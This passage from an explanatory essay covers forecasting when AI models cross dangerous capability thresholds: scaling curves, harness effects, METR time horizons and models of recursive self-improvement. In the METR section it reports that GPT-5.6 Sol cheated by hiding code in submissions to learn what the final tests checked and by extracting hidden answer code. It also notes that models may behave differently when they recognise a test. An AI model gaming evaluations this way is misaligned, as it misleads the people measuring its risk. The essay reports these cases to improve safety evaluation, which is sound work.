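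These results mostly rely on a convenient stand-in, the probability that the model produces a particular harmful sentence or keyword. The method also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what users will send. A developer may not know before release whether they are, and attackers who learn from their failures will send requests that differ from those in the test.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, address a related question: how many problems will a model solve if it can try each of them many times? If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

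1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Researchers often measure the share of problems a model solves within a few attempts, then extend the trend to more attempts on a logarithmic graph. Kazdan and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem in half of a set, and a one in 10,000 chance of solving any problem in the other half. It will solve about 45% of the set within 10 attempts and just over 50% within 100, so the curve appears to have levelled off. But it will solve about 82% within 10,000 attempts. The successes in the first 100 attempts come almost entirely from the easier half, so they give little information about the harder half.

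Kazdan and colleagues estimate how success rates vary from problem to problem instead of extending the average. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each problem. They also give more attempts to the hardest problems, because the easy ones have little effect on the long-run result. They compared their predictions with 10,000 real attempts per problem, and the new method matched or beat the older ones in every case they tried.

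The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't apply to a model that corrects its code after seeing an error message, or to an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. It also can't make up for too little data. If every attempt at a problem fails, the success rate could be one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

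Both methods forecast the behaviour of a model that already exists. In reactor terms, they are more like counting for longer at one rod position than like moving the rods. They can show that a released model will become dangerous at a large enough scale of use, but they do not predict what its successor will be able to do.

### Curves from thousands of existing models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected test results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves, rather than training a series of models. Because the models differ in their data and post-training, their scores vary widely even at the same compute. The researchers estimate a capability boundary rather than an average. This boundary is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed.

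An S-shaped curve fitted to the boundary rises with the logarithm of compute and then levels off. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives scores of 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and comparing it with models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This error measures only the share of models below the boundary, so a few models could still score well above it. Across all six tests, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute improved the estimate, but much of the apparent accuracy came from how little the best scores changed between periods.

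Zhang and colleagues compared the two periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models. Their results show that a curve can remain valid for later models of a familiar size, which is different from forecasting over a factor of 1,000, as OpenAI did.

The boundary for mathematics kept rising. More of the newer models exceeded it than the curve allowed, so a developer using the older curve would have overestimated the compute needed to reach a given score. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training method could raise the boundary on other tests too. They would detect this and refit the curve only after the more capable models already existed and too many of them had scored above it.

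## What can raise or hide capability without showing on a scaling curve?

Developers can make a model more capable while barely changing its training compute or loss, and a curve plotted against either will miss the gain. A test can also read too low or too high for reasons unrelated to the distance to the threshold, just as a badly placed neutron detector can.

### Three years of progress at almost the same loss

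Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss hardly moved. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the models' loss on unseen data after the first stage of training, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 with little difference in loss.

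The models' abilities changed far more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares models by the length of software task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human programmer. The length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to, by implication, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, a 90-fold increase at nearly constant loss.

Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of how OpenAI cuts text into tokens, the small pieces that a model predicts one at a time. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed its method of cutting text after GPT-4, which could hide real progress if the graph isn't corrected for it. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 900 units. If the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If a new method cuts it into 900 tokens, the loss is 1.00, although the predictions are just as good. thezvi thinks the graph's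 shape is unlikely to be an artefact, and attributes most of the gains in those years to post-training and to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal while adding little to its total training compute. Suppose it accounts for about 1% of the total. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, but the next tenfold increase raises it by another 83%. If both steps improve the model equally, a plot of capability against total compute will show a near-vertical rise followed by a much gentler one. A forecast would be badly wrong if it extrapolated from the steep part or from a line fitted before the steep part began.

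The obvious remedy is to plot reinforcement learning separately. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this for mathematics. They trained 63 models on more than 50,000 problems, using versions of the openly available Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their formula is

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

Here L is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model of size N learns. If k is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the share of wrong answers by about 21%, for example from 60% to 48%.

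Larger models learn more efficiently, up to a limit:

k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

K is the highest possible slope, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A model reaches three-quarters of K at three times N₀ and nine-tenths at nine times N₀. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. They could also predict the rest of a training run from its early steps. The same formula fitted a second model family, Llama 3.

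These results are encouraging, but the largest model was only 2.25 times the size of the next largest. The models also improved mainly at mathematics, including problems from outside the training set. They improved only slightly at coding and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. A developer would therefore need a separate curve for each dangerous skill, and would have to train models in that skill to produce it.

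Finding enough examples may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found that they could repeat a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without significantly reducing performance. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems at the expense of the general skill.

### Longer computation, tools and better algorithms

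A finished model can do better by computing for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it charted the model's scores on a mathematics contest. It left the numbers off the compute axes, but a rough reading suggests that 100 times as much computation at answer time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about a third to two-thirds. At that slope, matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

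Capability also follows a curve as answer-time computation increases, and users can increase that computation after the developer has finished training. A model that stays below a threshold when it runs for a minute might cross it when someone pays for a day. To give a conservative estimate, a developer would have to test at the largest budget an attacker could plausibly afford, or extend the curve to that budget.

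Scores do not always rise smoothly with reasoning effort. In one set of tests on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, twice its score at the low setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The highest setting also cost less to run than the low one, about $26,000 against $38,000, so spending is a poor measure of reasoning effort. Gains usually shrink as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

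Tools also raise ability, but their effect is harder to plot on any axis. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze game, it wrote one to find a path, one to fight guards and one to predict where patrols would move, then checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Better tools could therefore move an existing model past a threshold without any change to the model.

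Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, which shifts the whole scaling curve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, described earlier, efficiency triples. If a developer forecasts that a threshold lies at nine times today's compute, two such years would bring it down to today's level, even if the forecast was right for the old algorithms.

Plotting capability against loss avoids part of this problem, because better algorithms for the first stage of training lower the loss. It still leaves out gains from reasoning, a weakness that OpenAI acknowledges, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Loss can also start to fall faster, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and a forecast based on the flat years before that would have predicted dates that were far too late. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety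 Limits* reports that the company attributes the much faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute.

People outside the companies usually can't draw these curves, so they mostly plot ability against release date instead. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes data on the first stage of training as closely guarded trade secrets. Anthropic let METR see its compute data for the investigation described earlier. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

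### Time horizons near the limit of the test

The best-known plot of this kind uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR gives each model many tasks that people have also done and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

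METR can estimate h well only if the suite includes tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and β is 1. A model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 67% of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon would complete 80%. With ten such tasks, the two models would differ by little more than one success on average, which is less than the random variation. METR warned in May 2026 that its horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks of that length.

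The uncertainty grew as models approached this limit. The table combines figures from Lee and from METR's evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, later, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model and scoring | 50% time horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 | 1.25–5.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5–66 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 | 8 |
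| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 | 13–11,400 | 880 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as success | Over 270 | – | – |

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts instead left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and raised the upper end of the interval to more than a year of non-stop work.

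Scoring the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. But evaluators concerned with hacking might not want to ignore them, since finding a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skills as hacking. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered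 useful. Longer tasks raise the ceiling of the measurement, but a model's result on a coding task with an automatic check may be a poor guide to its ability to choose a research direction.

### One model, two scores

Evaluators connect a model to a test with a program called a harness, which controls what information the model receives and retains. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness determined whether a model's score was middling or nearly perfect.

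OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

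ARC Prize now reports two results for each model where it can. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that the developer designed. These are Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize has not made public:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
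|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness raised Astra's score by 36 points at the maximum setting and by more than 80 at the low one, so an evaluator can't use a fixed correction to convert scores without the harness into scores with it. If the harness changed every score by the same proportion, it would matter little for a trend, just as an unknown source strength cancels in a 1/M plot.

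Many people made a simpler mistake and compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did so. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, since every model gets the same treatment. For a safety threshold, the higher score matters more, because someone trying to misuse a model would use whatever setup worked best. Elicitation (trying to bring out what a model can do) always gives a lower limit on ability, since a better setup may exist. Sol already had its extra ability when its official score was 7.8%, so a developer relying on that score would have thought the model further from a threshold than it was.

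Tests can also become too easy to show further gains in capability. According to OpenAI, this had happened to most of the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4. Faulty questions also make scores level off below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and its developer may mistake this plateau for a limit on the model.

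### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have to decide which curve to extend. METR's original analysis fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to 15 of the same models. A sigmoid starts out like an exponential, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and then levels off at twice the height it had at that point. Their paper, published in February 2026, put the inflection point in the past, at 6 June 2025.

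The early part of a sigmoid is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. When the sigmoid is at 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher. At the inflection point the exponential is twice as high, but an interval as wide as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose upper end is five times its lower end, can easily contain both values.

The fitting method also matters. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise the error in the horizon itself, so the most recent models influence the fit most. The sigmoid's average squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's, but the exponential had not been fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative rather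 than a refutation.

The two curves soon give very different forecasts. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's time horizons for two models released shortly before and after the sigmoid's inflection point: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The sigmoid's ceiling would therefore be roughly 3.3 hours. The table compares this ceiling with two exponentials that start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.7 hours, one doubling every seven months and the other every four, the rate in METR's later plot.

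| Date | S-curve (hours) | Doubling every 7 months (hours) | Doubling every 4 months (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| November 2026 | 3.3 | 9 | 22 |
| November 2027 | 3.3 | 29 | 170 |
| November 2028 | 3.3 | 95 | 1,400 |

If a developer set a threshold at 40 hours, the faster exponential would reach it in about 16 months and the slower one in about 27, while the S-curve would never reach it.

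Results from later models are evidence against the S-curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as Ge and colleagues' paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR had by then changed its tasks in a way that raised some earlier values, so the S-curve's equivalent ceiling on the new tasks might be four or five hours. That is near the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, but even Sol's lowest estimate was above 11 hours.

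Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for reasoning. They show mathematically that a product of such curves can look exponential as long as each new technology takes off while the previous one levels off, but growth stops once the final one levels off. On this view, extending METR's exponential means assuming that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. In its November update, METR found no such flattening on tasks with automatic checks, although a few months may be too short to show it.

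Equal steps on the time-horizon graph are unequal steps in difficulty, just as equal lengths of control rod add unequal reactivity. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In Lee's figures, the time horizons of leading models rose from 4 to 40 minutes between GPT-4 and o1, mostly within this easy range, and then from 40 minutes to 12 hours in less time. If Fithian is right, ability sped up by more than the graph suggests.

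### What a general trend can say about one threshold

Forecasters can rely less on any one benchmark by combining many. The Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The trend in the index over successive models includes the combined effects of compute, algorithms and post-training, so forecasters don't have to measure each one separately.

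METR relied on this kind of evidence when its time-horizon measurements for Sol failed. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Relying on the trend was reasonable, because Sol would have had to depart from it by a large margin to cross that threshold. But OpenAI had supplied the other scores, and an argument from the trend is weakest when a model is an exception to it.

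Combining benchmarks into an index doesn't remove a fault they share. Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can check. Infobae reports that METR warned that Anthropic's version of the index might exaggerate real improvement for this reason. When Epoch's staff tried six models on tasks from their daily work, none of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard they would expect of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

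Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case using OpenAI's internal research tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. For a threshold that requires long, messy work, a warning based on the general trend may therefore come too early, which is safer than too late.

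For a narrow skill, the error can go the other way. In a simple average of 20 tests, a 40-point jump on one hacking test raises the average by only two points, so a general index could rise at its usual pace while a model crossed a cybersecurity threshold.

Trends over released models also lag behind what developers have. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. If abilities double every four months, a four-month delay in release hides a full doubling. As thezvi notes, the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic's progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but the unreleased models do not support that view.

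OpenAI's mathematics results came as a surprise even though the company could measure the loss of its unreleased models. It had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and important results began to appear when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI says nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at that loss. It now expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and may not yet be testing for them.

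## Does AI research feedback have a critical point that could be seen coming?

Economic models of AI research contain a critical point, corresponding to k = 1, at which an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement of at least the same size. Most estimates so far put AI research below this point. But nobody can measure the strength of the feedback directly, and the pace of progress and the share of research that AI does are both poor proxies for it.

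### The reactor formula applied to research

A simple model shows what an approach to this point might look like. It is only an illustration, borrowed from reactor physics and not from any study of AI. Suppose human researchers produce S units of progress a year, and each unit of progress, whoever made it, lets AI systems add k more. The total follows the same series as the neutrons in a subcritical core:

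total progress = S × (1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k)

The speed-up from AI is therefore 1/(1 − k), and anyone who could measure it could work out k.

| Speed-up | k | Speed-up if k rises by another 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 20 |

If research followed this formula, a company would get good warning of the critical point, because each doubling of the speed-up would halve the remaining distance to k = 1, where the inverse of the speed-up would reach zero. But the formula assumes constant human effort, a constant k, no delay and unlimited computing power, and none of these assumptions holds.

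*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If a company's progress doubled because it doubled its staff, an observer who ignored the hiring would credit AI with a k of 0.5 when the true figure was zero. Reactor operators would make the same mistake if someone installed a stronger neutron source without telling them.

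Delay causes the opposite error. An observer who measures the speed-up too early, like a reactor operator who counts too soon, would think the critical point was further away than it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses half a year as a plausible time for an improvement in AI to affect later research. Suppose k jumps from zero to 0.9. After 18 months, only three rounds of improvement have affected research, and the speed-up is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4. From this, the formula gives a k of 0.71. The speed-up would take 43 rounds, or 21.5 years, to come within 1% of its final value of 10.

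In practice k would not stay constant for even a year. It could rise as models improve and fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. A shortage of computing power could also hide k. If a company had only enough chips to test three times as many ideas as before, its speed-up would stop near 3 however many good ideas its models produced. The inverse of the speed-up would level off at about a third, and the company might conclude that feedback had stopped growing. More chips could then cause a large acceleration at once.

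### Yudkowsky and the first reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, predicted in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that an AI would at some point improve very quickly, over weeks or hours instead of years. He expected its progress to be uneven, partly because good opportunities for improvement are unevenly spread.

Yudkowsky has used Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, to explain how a sudden change could follow a long period in which little seems to happen. Enrico Fermi's team built the pile layer by layer in 1942 and brought it to a k of about 1.0006. The last layer was much like the ones before it, but before it was added every chain of fissions died out, and afterward the reaction could grow. Similarly, an ordinary-looking improvement might take an AI past the point where its improvements sustain themselves. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls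 the central issue the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gains by applying its intelligence to its own design.

The comparison is a good argument that the effects of feedback can change greatly at a threshold, but weaker evidence that the change would be fast. At k = 1.0006, the neutron level in Fermi's pile doubled only about every two minutes, because delayed neutrons slowed the growth. His team also knew roughly which layer would make the pile critical, because they had measured the neutrons after each addition and extrapolated. An AI company would need to know both how strong its feedback is and how long each round takes.

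### When AI does all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers an extreme case in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software would make the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, which would in effect increase their number. But each further improvement would be harder to find.

The outcome depends on a number called r, which is how many times software capability doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of capability takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last one. The AI researchers, however, are now working twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.89 times as long. The general rule is

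time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r)/2

This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1. The table starts from a doubling time of six months, Forethought's estimate for the efficiency of AI software before any such automation.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
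| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 29 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 2 months |
| 2.0 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 8 days |

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. But both rates are uncertain. One analysis Forethought cites found that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The top of that interval is almost three times the bottom, so estimates of r would vary by the same factor even if the growth in research effort were known exactly.

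More recent figures don't narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from a 1.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, for the first stage of training small models, to a tenfold yearly gain for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the lower figure gives an r of about 0.4 and the higher one about 2.1. Automated research would slow down at the lower value of r and accelerate sharply at the higher one.

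Forethought also recognises that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and that training a new model can take months. It argues that better algorithms could make both experiments and training runs faster. That is plausible, but the speedups would have to happen repeatedly, because the eight-day doubling in the table would be impossible if each improvement still needed a three-month training run.

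### A critical point before full automation

AI does not yet do all the research, so r alone can't show how close the critical point is. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to find the strength of the feedback loop:

loop strength = (return to research effort) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI)

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The return to research effort corresponds to r. If the loop strength is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even when the company adds no people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, progress slows once people and chips stop growing.

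In Forethought's extreme case, research effort doubles whenever software does, so the product of the last two quantities is 1 and the loop strength equals r. If r is 1.2, the loop strength reaches 1 when that product is only 0.83. The critical point could therefore come while people still do an important part of the research. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

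The reactor formula reappears in this model, with the loop strength in place of k. If other inputs grow steadily and the loop strength stays constant below 1, algorithmic progress settles at the rate those inputs would produce directly, divided by 1 minus the loop strength. Here the loop strength multiplies a rate of growth rather than a fixed amount of progress.

A loop can also pass 1 and then drop back below it. Suppose an algorithm has two necessary parts, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's computing to zero, the whole algorithm would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could also end one. But better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and this further loop could keep the acceleration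 going.

The acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. AI systems could become much better at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making code run faster, and use those abilities to improve the next system. They might still improve slowly at tasks that call for judgement. A company could then pass the critical point without its models becoming much more useful in the wider economy.

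### Would anyone notice the crossing?

Burtsev compares two effects of a small improvement in AI research ability. The improvement makes later research more productive, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. He divides the first effect by the second to get a reproduction number, which is critical at 1. Suppose an improvement could raise later productivity by 30%, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system. If the next improvement is 10% harder to find, the reproduction number is 15/10, or 1.5.

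A company could pass a reproduction number of 1 without seeing any sign of it. In Burtsev's model, how fast a small lead grows also depends on the pace of research and the length of the development cycle. With a half-year cycle and a reproduction number of 1.1, a small lead would take about 87 years to double at the slow baseline pace he uses for his scenarios, and about 12 years at ten times that pace. No increase in pace could bring the doubling time below about 3.6 years unless the cycle became shorter. The development cycle limits the speed of growth much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor just above critical.

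Fast progress does not prove that AI research has crossed a critical point. More staff and chips can speed up research even while each improvement contributes less to the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly notes that progress can accelerate from year to year even as each further improvement takes more work.

Burtsev also simulates how long AI would take to reach broad competence and a level of ability far above it. The table shows his results alongside the peak reproduction number his formula gives for each scenario.

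| Peak reproduction number | Years to the first level | Further years to the second level |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback in these scenarios to produce different kinds of outcome, and no data yet establish its actual value, so they are not forecasts. They show that feedback well below the critical point can bring the second level forward by more than 20 years. In the scenario where the reproduction number peaks at 1.06, it falls back below 1 well before AI reaches the first level, and there is no explosion. A forecaster would need to know how far above 1 the number will go and how long it will stay there, which an extrapolation to the critical point does not give.

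A company also can't be sure that it is subcritical by measuring only itself. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each company looks subcritical on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Two subcritical pieces of uranium can become critical in the same way when they are close enough to exchange neutrons.

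### Estimates of the feedback so far

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate with public data. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. They measured AI ability on Epoch's Capabilities Index and found that the feedback loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model that upgrade would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

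The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appeared to be strengthening.

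They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it of little use as evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would mean a loop strength of only about 0.14 to 0.28.

The conclusion is less secure than these figures suggest. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the loop needs only about 7% per point, so Anthropic's 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have a larger effect. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

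Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, research had diminishing returns, and there was no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

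METR's investigation of Anthropic has since weakened the last of these reasons. It found that the company's index of benchmark scores had been growing about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase, according to Noahpinion. AI would then account for 0.72 of the 1.9, which gives a k of about 0.38 in the simple reactor formula. METR's confidence interval for the 1.9 figure, 1.5 to 2.8, gives a k between about 0.27 and 0.51. The true k could be higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period and some of the recent improvements have not yet had their full effect.

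These figures are well above Naam's but still below 1, and they depend heavily on METR's guess about the cause. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports two objections from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said that Anthropic had removed so much data from the public report that outsiders could not check it, and that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training the final model uses only a small part of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Faster growth in compute for experiments could also speed up progress.

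Noahpinion cites an economic analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that reaches a similar conclusion. They agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress now costs more, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. So a company may be making progress twice as fast even though its feedback is still too weak to sustain that pace without a growing budget.

In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic then warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, as Hyperdimensional reports, and by 10 November it had concluded that it met it. In the reactor formula, this threshold lies roughly halfway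 to the critical point, so an alarm there is reasonable if k is rising slowly but late if k is rising fast.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

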